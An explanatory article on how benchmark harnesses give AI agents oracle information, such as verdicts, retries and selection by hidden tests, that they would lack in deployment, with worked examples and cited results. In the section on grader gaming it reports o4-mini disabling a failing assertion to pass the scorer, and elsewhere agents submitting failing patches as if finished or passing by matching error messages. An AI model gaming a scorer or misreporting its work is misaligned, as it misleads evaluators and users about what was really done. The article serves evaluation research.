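# How evaluation harnesses give AI agents oracle information they would lack in deployment

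## What oracle information is and how a test can supply it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task, reading the result of each action before taking the next. Developers, buyers and government evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked tasks. They use the share of tasks solved to estimate how well the agent would do for a real user. The estimate is too high when the test gives the agent information about the right answer that it would lack in real use. This is called oracle information, after the software-testing term "oracle", which means whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. It can be as little as the word "wrong" after a failed try.

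### One bug, from prompt to score

Much of the evidence comes from tests of bug fixing. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 past bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the code change that resolved it. One task, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django's username check accepted names with an invisible line break at the end because the pattern for valid names ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The pattern should have ended in `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. Two validators had the same error, one for ASCII names and one for names in any alphabet.

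In the test, the agent receives the text of the bug report and a copy of the code from just before the developers fixed the bug. Everything else depends on the harness, the software around the model that writes the prompt, provides the tools and environment, limits the number of attempts and runs the scoring. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from an evaluation harness, which runs the tests and grades them. Either can give the agent information it should not have, so "harness" here means both.

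Anthropic describes a run in which its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model fixed a bug. It gave the model a prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model looked through the code, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the source and ran the script again. It submitted after 12 steps, though other tasks took more than 100.

The harness runs its scorer only then. The scorer decides whether, or how well, the agent succeeded. It applies the agent's change to the code and runs two groups of tests. The first group comes from the developers' own fix and includes at least one test that fails on the old code and passes once the bug is gone. The second group checks that nothing else broke, and the median SWE-bench task has 51 of these tests. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. Hidden tests are tests that decide the score and that the agent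 is not meant to see. Anthropic noted that, because of hidden tests, the model often submits a failing patch as though the job were done.

### A question to ask of each item

An item the agent receives in a test is oracle information if the agent would not have it at the same moment in real use, for similar effort or expense, and if it bears on what the right answer is or whether an answer is right.

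In the Django example, a deployed agent would have the bug report, because a user would paste it in, along with the code and the tests already in the project. It would not have the tests that arrived with the fix, because those do not exist yet when a user asks for the fix. The user also might not know which files the fix will change. Jimenez and colleagues gave models exactly those files in a setting they labelled "oracle", which they called less realistic for that reason. Information can also count as oracle information because it would cost too much to supply. A company could pay three engineers to review every draft of a one-line fix, but an agent that needs those reviews to succeed will not get them.

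Whether an input is oracle information depends on the intended use, so a fixed list of forbidden inputs can't settle it. *Are We Measuring Anticipation?* (2026) makes this point about software that predicts the next step of a procedure on video. A correct list of the earlier steps is oracle information if the software would have to work them out from the images in practice, but it is ordinary input in a workplace that keeps a reliable log of each step.

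### The same task with the scorer silent and with it answering

Suppose the agent corrects the ASCII validator but overlooks the other one, and the hidden tests cover both. Without feedback from the scorer, the agent can check its fix only with its own script. The script tests an ASCII name, which the validator now correctly rejects, so the agent submits and fails the task. A real user would have received the same incomplete fix.

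A harness can run the hidden tests on each submission and return a verdict, a message telling the agent whether its submission was right or wrong. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of programming-contest problems, gives this example: "Wrong Answer at testcase 1 (Score: 0/100)". The version of its prompt without feedback says only that it is uncertain whether the code passes. For the Django agent, the word "wrong" alone would be enough, because it shows that the work is unfinished even though it names neither validator. Given that verdict, the agent searches again, finds the second pattern, corrects it and passes. The benchmark records the task as solved, although the model hasn't changed and a user would have received its first patch.

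The oracle gap measures this difference. Let S(I) be the share of tasks an agent solves with information I, and let O be the oracle information. The gap is S(I + O) − S(I), the score with oracle access minus the score without it, on the same tasks and with the same budget. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) similarly defines an oracle as an idealised system with perfect knowledge of the hidden state. This oracle has the same constraints and costs as the real system and differs only in what it knows and which actions it may take. Under this definition, the value of information also depends on which actions are available. For example, a verdict on a submission is useless to an agent that may submit only once. More information never makes the best possible agent do worse, but an actual agent can misuse it, so a measured gap can be small or even negative.

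*BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly this comparison on 56 tasks in which an agent builds a web service from a written specification. Without feedback from the scorer, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 2 tasks. The researchers then added a tool that ran the hidden tests on demand and returned pass or fail, plus the stage of any failure (build, startup or tests). The tool did not reveal the tests or any error messages. With it, the model solved 7 tasks, including the original 2, a gain of about 9 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it rests on five extra tasks for one model. The feedback also did not always lead to a solution. On one task, the agent ran out of fixes to try after nine failures and submitted anyway, with calls to the tool still unused.

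*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison that varied the feedback a bug-fixing agent received. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers judged solvable. SWE-bench Pro is a separate benchmark on which the same model scores lower.

| Model and benchmark | No test feedback | Feedback from tests the same model wrote | Feedback from hidden tests |
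|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 69.4% |

For GPT-5.6, hidden tests added 8.2 points on Verified and 11.8 on Pro. Those figures overstate the oracle gap somewhat, because the agent without feedback submitted its first patch, while the agents with feedback could revise theirs up to five times, and some of the gain may come from that extra work. Comparing the two right-hand columns is fairer because both allow revision, and it reduces the gain to 4.0 points on Verified and 11.1 on Pro. The model's own tests therefore produced about half of the original gain on Verified and almost none of it on Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro requires broader coverage, since its median task has three tests that the fix must turn from fail to pass, compared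 with one for Verified.

### Five channels

Verdicts are the most visible channel. The agent learns that its answer was wrong and tries again. In selection by hidden tests, the agent makes several attempts and the harness keeps one that passes, without telling the agent anything. Repeated scores let an agent that may submit many times work out the hidden answers from changes in its score. Reachable answers are solutions available in the test environment or on the web. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term "solution contamination" for solving a task with information beyond what was intended and what the realistic setting would offer. Hints reveal where the problem lies or what the solution looks like, and can come from the prompt, the surrounding files or a simulated user. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) describes simulated users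 that reveal more than an ideal one would.

A test can supply oracle information through these channels unintentionally. In *Beyond the Verdict*, the harness kept any starting program that already had full marks instead of asking the model to revise it, even in the condition without feedback. The model saw no verdict in that condition, but the harness still used the score to protect correct programs from revisions that might have broken them.

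### Checks that the user also has

Feedback during a run is legitimate when it comes from a deployable check, meaning one that a real user could also practically run. An agent can retry against such a check as often as the budget allows without making its score misleading.

The clearest case is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. The checker gives the same answer in a test as on a mathematician's own machine. An agent that fails forty times before producing a proof that Lean accepts would have done the same for a mathematician who left it running overnight. But the theorem must first be stated in Lean. If the benchmark provides that formal statement and the user would start from a sentence in English, the test has given the agent a translation that the user would not have supplied.

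For software, the nearest equivalent is a project's existing tests. Aider (2024), an open-source coding assistant, used them on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Its harness retried each task up to six times until the edit applied cleanly and the existing tests passed. The hidden tests ran only afterwards, to compute the score. First attempts solved 20.3% of the tasks, and the whole procedure solved 26.3%. Any developer could have run the same loop, so the higher score did not depend on oracle information. But the check was weak, since only 61 of the 208 first attempts that passed it were correct fixes.

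An agent can also write its own checks. In another Django task, Tao and colleagues describe a first patch that checked an argument's type only when the argument was non-empty, so an empty list went unchecked. A separate agent had written a test for that case using only the bug report and the unfixed code, with no information from the developers' later fix. The first patch failed the test, and the next patch corrected the error. But an agent that trusts a bad test will revise a good patch to satisfy it, and for this reason Qwen's own tests lowered its score by 3.9 points.

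Some items are only partly oracle information. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) adds pieces of oracle information to an agent's prompt and measures what each contributes. One piece consists of the command for running a project's old tests and the list of those that must still pass after the fix. A user has the tests and could find the command, but the list is oracle information because the benchmark's makers produced it by running the tests with the finished fix in place.

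### Three neighbouring problems

People often discuss oracle information together with test data in a model's training set. For the username bug, OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the task's identifier, and the model reproduced the description and the fix, down to the change from `$` to `\Z`. *Glasseek* (2026), which concerns search agents, calls this internal leakage and uses external leakage for cases where the agent retrieves the answer during the run. Memorised answers are in the model before the harness starts, so withholding the scorer's feedback does not remove them. They can raise scores both with and without oracle access, so a small oracle gap is no evidence that a model has not seen the test.

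Grader gaming differs from using oracle information. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, use the term for cases where an agent exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to get a high mark without doing the intended task. In one of CAISI's runs, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion (a built-in sanity check) fail, and it disabled the assertion instead, which took no knowledge of the right answer. They found successful grader gaming in at least 0.2% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and at least 4.8% on an internal set of hacking tasks. The two problems can occur together, since an agent that has seen the hidden tests can write code that returns exactly the values needed to pass them. A better scorer would stop an agent from passing by disabling the assertion, but preventing the use of oracle information requires closing the channel that carries it.

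Scorers can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the bug report, so many valid fixes failed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-bench's tests also often accept patches that leave the bug in place. When Guo and colleagues added 640 tests to their original 7,250, the share of tasks GPT-5.5 solved fell from 55.4% to 28.6%. Even when the tests are correct, code that passes them can be unfit to use. On 18 real tasks, METR (2025), an independent evaluator, found that agents often wrote working code with too little test coverage or poor formatting and quality.

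A wrong scorer can nonetheless widen the oracle gap. An agent that reads the error message about `get_annotation` can add a function of that name and pass without helping the user. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro found 249 of its 731 public tasks broken, some because the hidden tests enforced requirements that the prompt never mentioned. Part of the 11-point gap that Tao and colleagues measured on that benchmark may therefore come from agents learning those requirements through hidden-test feedback rather than from fixing more bugs.

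## Telling the agent it was wrong and letting it try again

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), has a setting that lets an agent submit again after a wrong answer. Inspect's *ReAct Agent* documentation describes the setting for `react()`, a general-purpose agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

### How the loop runs in Inspect

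The model works on the task until it calls a tool named `submit()` with its answer. If the evaluator has allowed several attempts, Inspect then runs the task's main scorer on that answer. If the score is 1.0, the answer is correct and the run ends. Otherwise the model receives a message that the answer was wrong and continues in the same conversation until it submits a correct answer or runs out of attempts.

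The default is one attempt, so the agent never gets to act on a verdict. The documentation's example agent allows three attempts at capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles in which the agent proves success by finding a secret string, the flag. The version of *Cybench* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks adapted to Inspect, also has a setting for the number of incorrect submissions allowed.

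Telling an agent that its flag is wrong helps more when the agent can't easily judge the flag itself. An agent that finds a string of the form `picoCTF{...}` in a file has little reason to doubt it. But one task in 3CB, the Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark, asks the agent to build the flag from the names of three users on a computer, some of whom may be hidden or deleted. If one name is wrong, the agent can't tell by looking at the flag. When the harness replies "incorrect", the agent learns that it should keep searching, whereas an intruder listing the users of a real machine would get no such message.

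Evaluators can also replace the standard "incorrect" message with their own text, including text that a function generates for each submission, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.agent* reference. A function that named the failing check would give the agent a hint as well as a verdict, but the setting would still be `attempts=3`. The same reference lists an option, off by default, that lets human testers check their score while they work. A comparison between people and models would be unfair if only one side could do this.

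Some retries in Inspect give the agent no oracle information because they don't depend on whether its answer is right. If the model stops calling tools, Inspect sends it a standard reminder to continue or submit. Inspect also has an option to repeat a request after a content filter blocks the reply.

### A turn limit that set the number of attempts

The Inspect version of 3CB accidentally gave agents extra verdicts on their answers. Each challenge's `max_turns` setting is meant to limit how many cycles of action the agent may take. The changelog in Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* records that the code passed this number to `react()` as `attempts`. On a challenge with a limit of ten turns, the agent could have submitted ten answers and learned after each failure that it was wrong. The maintainers fixed the error on 1 May 2026, and runs now end after `max_turns`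 cycles, as in the original benchmark.

The maintainers did not state how the error affected scores. Their page lists a success rate of 81.8% for GPT-4o, against 73% in the original 3CB paper, but this difference does not measure the error's effect. They do not say which version of the code produced their figure, its standard error is 11.6 points, and they attribute differences from the paper to prompting and to how the agent communicates with the environment. The faulty default may also have been short-lived, since the port had switched to `react()` only on 21 April.

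The fix raised the first part of the benchmark's version number from 3 to 4. When that number differs between two runs, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* advises readers to check whether the changes make the comparison unfair. This fix could make it unfair, because a version 3 run may have included many scored submissions per challenge.

### What extra attempts do to a score

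Suppose an agent passes the scorer with probability p on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. It therefore solves the task within k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.4, the formula gives a pass rate of 40% with one attempt, 64% with two and 78.4% with three. The third attempt adds less than the second because it counts only on tasks where the first two failed. Since p is the chance of passing the scorer, each extra submission also gives a lax scorer another chance to accept a wrong answer.

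Retries can change which of two agents looks better. Suppose agent A solves each task with probability 0.4, while agent B solves half the tasks with probability 0.9 and never solves the other half.

| | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 64% | 78.4% |
| Agent B | 45% | 49.5% | 49.95% |

B leads by 5 points on one attempt but trails by 28 on three. A user who can't check answers should prefer B, which is right more often the first time, while one who can check them reliably and is willing to wait for three attempts should prefer A. Publishing only the three-attempt score would mislead the first user into choosing A.

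An evaluator also can't work out the three-attempt score from the one-attempt score alone. Putting B's average of 0.45 into the formula gives 83.4%, but the true figure is about 50% because B's retries fall mostly on tasks it can never solve. The error is always an overestimate, because for a given average, independent retries help an agent most when all tasks are equally hard for it, and less when some are easy and others hopeless. To predict the effect of retries, an evaluator needs success rates for individual tasks, which means running each task several times.

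### Why real retries are not independent

Even on a single task, an agent's second attempt in Inspect depends on its first. The agent still has the first attempt in the conversation, including what it learned along the way, and it knows that its answer was wrong. A bug-fixing agent benefits from having already read the code, and may have a script that reproduces the fault. On a multiple-choice question, the verdict also eliminates an option. With four options and four attempts, an agent that knows nothing but never repeats a rejected answer is certain to succeed, while four independent guesses would include the right answer only 68% of the time.

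Seeing the earlier attempt can also make a model do worse. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) compared models that solved a problem from scratch with models that first saw an incorrect solution. On 21 competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 58.6% to 20.5% and GPT-5 from 91.1% to 84.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. Scores still dropped substantially when the model was told outright that the earlier solution was wrong, except on the general-knowledge test MMLU. In a number puzzle where solutions can be compared step by step, the new solutions were closer in structure to the rejected one than solutions written from scratch were.

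The incorrect solutions in that experiment came from a few open models, so they were often not the tested model's own. The researchers also chose problems that those models solved only some of the time. Both choices make the setting somewhat different from an ordinary retry, but retries can help most on problems like these.

An agent's training also affects how much it gains from a verdict. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, trained two versions of a small mathematics model. One got a single attempt at each training question. The other got up to five and was told after each failure that its answer was wrong. Allowing a second attempt at test time raised the single-attempt version's score from 42.3% to 43.2% and the multi-attempt version's from 45.6% to 52.5%. Given the verdict and another try, the first version therefore corrected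 under 2% of its failures and the second about 13%.

Neither result comes near what the formula predicts. If attempts were independent and all problems equally hard, a model that scored 45.6% on its first attempt would reach 70.4% after two and 91.2% after four. The multi-attempt model reached 53.8% after four. Some of the shortfall must come from problems the model couldn't solve and some from repeated mistakes, but we can't tell from these averages how much each contributed.

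The multi-attempt model also knew how many attempts it had left. Its training rewarded a correct answer equally on any attempt, which Chung and colleagues intended to encourage early exploration. An agent trained this way might take more risks on its first submission when it expects two more. If so, the first submission in a three-attempt run would be a poor substitute for a separate single-attempt run.

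### Reflexion, and what happened without the labels

Retrying after a verdict spread early in research on language agents. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) proposed an agent that, after a failed trial, writes a short note about what went wrong and keeps up to three such notes for later trials. The agent learns from its mistakes without any change to the model's weights. The method needs some signal of failure, which came from different sources in different experiments.

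For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the harness checked the agent's answer against the answer key between trials and told the agent whether it was correct. The agent retried failed questions until it had failed three times in a row. Shinn and colleagues reported a gain of 20 points over their baselines on 100 questions. The baseline agents, which retried without writing notes, solved none of the questions they had failed at first, another sign that repeated attempts are far from independent.

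In AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the harness could decide when the agent should reflect without knowing the answer. It either asked a language model to judge or used a simple rule, which triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With the rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. For programming, the agent could write its own tests. Shinn and colleagues objected that some earlier coding systems were not eligible to report a pass@1 score because they relied on the benchmark's true test cases, though the same objection applies to Shinn and colleagues' own HotpotQA result.

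Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what such methods achieve without the answer key. They had a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the harness used the known correct answers to stop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) and HotpotQA.

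| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Every score rose with the labels and fell without them. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA, so the smaller differences are uncertain. GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA is probably due in part to the review request, which may have pushed the model towards another option. Huang and colleagues tried three differently worded requests on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. In one, they told the model that its answer might be correct or incorrect. Accuracy fell every time, though the size of the drop varied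 a good deal.

The gains with labels do not require much skill at correcting errors either. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. After a wrong first answer, an agent that crossed out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would find the right one within two retries half the time. Guessing this way would lift GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached. It would have lifted GPT-4 to 91.0%, but GPT-4 scored only 85.5%.

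Huang and colleagues attributed much of the benefit of labels to keeping the model from changing right answers. On GSM8K without labels, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. With labels, the loop stopped at the first right answer, so the model couldn't change it.

Simple algebra shows how much this protection can matter. Let a be the share of answers that are right, r the chance that a right answer survives a round of revision, and c the chance that a round repairs a wrong one. After one round, the share of right answers is ra + c(1 − a). If a model starts at 80%, keeps 95% of its right answers and repairs 10% of its wrong ones, its accuracy without labels falls to 78% after one round and towards 67% with further rounds. With labels, right answers are left alone, so r becomes 1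 and accuracy rises to 82% after one round, even if the model still repairs only 10% of its wrong answers.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the general formula for this case. With a perfect verifier, accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − c)^t(1 − a₀), where a₀ is the accuracy of the first answers and c is the chance that a retry corrects a wrong answer. If a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, so that c = a₀ = p, this is the earlier retry formula with k = t + 1. Predicted accuracy approaches 100% over enough rounds, but only because the formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be corrected. That assumption doesn't hold for Agent B, which would stay at 50% no matter how many rounds it had.

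### Newer models with and without labels

Later experiments support the main finding but qualify the explanation. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. Each model answered, then revised its answer either unaided or after being told whether it was right. GPT-4o scored 80.1% at first, 79.1% after unaided revision and 86.5% after revision with the verdict. Llama 3.1 405B scored 77.6%, 75.7% and 81.6%. About a third of Llama's 5.9-point gain over unaided revision therefore reflects the 1.9 points that unaided revision lost.

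The models were much better at keeping right answers than at correcting wrong ones. They kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right. Of the answers they were told were wrong, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three remaining options. GPT-4o did about as well as guessing. Mistral Large and Llama corrected only about 17%, which suggests that they often stuck with the rejected answer or the reasoning behind it.

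Two newer models also did not improve with unaided revision. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. The prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with its earlier answer, which may encourage changes. On a separate task, rating film reviews, a more neutral prompt reduced the harm but did not remove it. Human annotators working under the same conditions improved on the mathematics questions, from 83% to 88% on average, so reconsidering answers could help on that task.

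A second pass can redo a calculation that the first got wrong, so it seems too strong as a general rule to say, as Tao, Friedland and colleagues do, that revision without outside information can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for redoing faulty work. The model reasons in separate steps, looks for the first faulty one, and restarts from just before it. The researchers tested eight open models on six reasoning benchmarks.

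When an oracle told the models which answers were wrong, the procedure achieved what Samanta and colleagues call a self-correction lift of 15 to 31%. When the models judged their own answers, the basic procedure corrected 10.8% of the wrong ones and spoiled 3.9% of the right ones. If those rates stayed fixed, revision would help a model whose first answers are right less than about 73% of the time and hurt a more accurate one, because it has more right answers to lose.

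As the loop ran longer, the models also got worse at recognising a right answer that was still in it. Samanta and colleagues name this checking step as the remaining bottleneck. A verdict from the scorer removes that bottleneck, so an agent that looks good at correcting itself in a test with verdicts may lack the ability to know when to stop, which it would need most in use.

These are mostly question-answering experiments. An agent with tools is better able to correct itself because it can run code and observe the result, which gives it new information even if it isn't told whether its answer was right. The bug-fixing results in the previous section fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 gained from tests it had written itself on one benchmark, but hardly at all on a harder one.

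### When an engineer would have the same feedback

Inspect's documentation defends multiple attempts as "often a good way to model the underlying domain", giving the example of an engineer who tries to fix a bug several times, with tests reporting success or failure. This is a fair description of how engineers work, and it justifies the retry loop if the engineer could run the scorer's tests, or equally good ones, before the bug is fixed.

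Agents in deployment can sometimes find out that an attempt failed and try again. A user may supply a failing test with the bug report, and a team porting a program to a new programming language may treat the old test suite as the definition of success. Retries are then part of the job, and the three-attempt score is the relevant one for a user who will pay for three attempts. The same may be true for an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked.

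The defence fails for the hidden tests in SWE-bench, which did not exist while the bug was open. An engineer fixing the bug has only the project's existing tests, which proved a weak check for Aider, and any new tests they write.

A user's reaction falls somewhere in between. Someone who installs a patch and finds the bug still there will say so, and the agent can try again. But checking the patch takes the user's time, and the user can report only the faults they notice. In the Django example, a person who tried only ASCII usernames would have missed the second fault, which the scorer caught. Three verdicts from the scorer are therefore more useful to the agent than three from a user, even if the user would put up with three rounds.

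An evaluator can model the engineer's situation more directly by leaving `attempts` at one and giving the agent the checks a user would have, as tools it can run at any time. The agent must then decide for itself when the work is done, and the hidden tests run once, after it submits.

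## Choosing the best of several attempts with the hidden tests

Hidden tests can raise a score even when the agent never sees their results, because the harness can run several attempts and keep one that passes. A user who ran the agent five times would have to choose among the five patches without those tests.

### Producing a right answer and recognising it

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, from precision, how often one can pick the right sample out of the collection. The common metric pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts passes the scorer, measures only coverage.

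In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They described pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. They also acknowledged that a programmer using autocomplete has no such tests and wants only one suggestion.

Chen and colleagues' results show how much the oracle contributed. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a version of their model called Codex-S solved 37.7% with one sample per problem and 77.5% when the tests chose among 100 samples. They also tried a rule that needs no tests, which picks the sample whose tokens the model rated most probable on average. That rule solved 44.5%, recovering about 7 of the 40 percentage points that selection by tests had added.

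The best sampling temperature also depends on the metric. A higher temperature makes a model's outputs more varied, which helps pass@100 because only one of the 100 samples has to pass. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A developer who tunes for pass@100 may therefore choose a temperature that makes a single answer worse.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per task and see whether any passes, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c samples that passed, and computed for each task

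pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

Suppose 2 of 10 samples pass and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three samples from ten, and 56 ways to choose three from the eight failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. If fewer than k samples failed, every group of k includes a correct one and the estimate is 100%.

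Putting the observed pass rate into the retry formula from the previous section gives 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% here, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Suppose the true pass rate is 0.5 and we draw two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. Neither sample passes a quarter of the time, one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The retry formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in those cases, which averages 62.5%. The estimator above gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%. The formula's bias makes retries look less useful than they are, whereas averaging over easy and hopeless tasks in the two-agent example made them look more useful.

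The estimator assumes that the samples are independent, so it does not apply to retries within one conversation.

### Where coverage runs far ahead of selection

Brown and colleagues sampled many more attempts per task. On SWE-bench Lite, the 300-task subset that Aider used, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. They chose the winning patch using the benchmark's own tests, which a user with an open bug would not have. They still describe the gain as a direct improvement in performance, because tests can check code automatically.

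The same problem affects the paper's cost comparison. Five DeepSeek attempts per task solved 29.6% of the tasks for $10.80 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per task solved 24.0% for $39. A buyer without the hidden tests would get five patches per bug and have to pay someone to choose among them.

For mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues also tested ways to choose an answer without the answer key. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples per problem to 98.44% at 10,000. They chose the final answer by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), or by a vote weighted with those scores. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting stalls because a right answer that turns up in one sample out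 of a hundred does not become the most common answer as more samples are drawn.

Very high coverage can also be weak evidence of competence. Pythia-160M, a model about a fiftieth the size of Llama-3-8B, raised its coverage on MATH from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses, since the scorer checks only the final answer. But guessing does not explain every correct answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct Llama answers to easier school problems and found over 90% of them sound, so a better checker would have had sound solutions to select.

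Selection can improve without the answer key. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results for its o1 model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples, so perfect selection could have added at most 7 points to the last score.

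### Five attempts with and without the tests

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for agents. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method had up to five attempts per task, and the agent started with a single tool for running commands. Every result is an average of two runs.

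In parallel sampling, the agent makes five independent attempts. If the harness uses the hidden tests, it returns any attempt that passes; otherwise, the model judges the five and picks one. In sequential refinement, each attempt starts from a summary of the previous one. The last attempt is the answer if the tests aren't used. If they are, the agent also learns whether the previous attempt passed.

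| Method (average of three models) | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Making five parallel attempts added 4.1 points when the model chose the best one and 14.4 when the hidden tests were used to choose. The resulting scores were 72.3% and 82.0%, an oracle gap of 9.7 points. The gap was 10.1 points for Opus 4.6, 7.9 for GPT-5.4 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4 mini. The differences between models are too small to read much into, given the noise. GPT-5.4 mini's single-attempt score, for example, was 59.4% in one condition and 56.9% in the other.

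The gap widened when Wang and colleagues doubled the number of attempts for Opus 4.6 from five to ten. Its score with selection by the hidden tests rose from 84.8% to 88.7%, while its score when it chose among the attempts itself fell from 74.7% to 73.6%. The extra attempts contained more correct answers, but the model did not choose a correct one more often.

Wang and colleagues define pass@1 as the average over all attempts, but they report 82.0% for parallel sampling in both the pass@1 and pass@5 columns, far above its single-attempt score. That figure counts only the attempt the tests selected, so it is a pass@5 score in both columns. Comparing it with refinement's pass@1 score of 76.9% would wrongly suggest that independent attempts beat refinement. It should be compared with refinement's pass@5 score of 87.1%, which is 5 points higher. The refinement agents could learn from earlier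 failures as well as benefit from the final selection. Without the tests, refinement trailed parallel sampling by 3 points.

### When the tests choose the harness

Harness evolution and harness scaling, the last two rows of the table, are less obvious forms of selection. In harness evolution, a second agent reads the transcripts from a batch of tasks and edits the harness's prompts, tools or memory, repeating this for several rounds. When tests are available, developers keep the harness with the best results. Harness scaling does the same for one task at a time, so every task ends up with its own harness. If developers report a chosen harness's score on the tasks they used to choose it, the hidden tests have influenced the agent before the scored run begins.

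Wang and colleagues give examples of edits from harness scaling that help with little beyond the task they were written for. For a task that involved compiling CompCert, a C compiler, the second agent added an instruction to install version 8.16.1 of a program that CompCert depends on. For a task that involved counting tokens in a dataset, it wrote the dataset's settings, column details and the correct way to count into the prompt.

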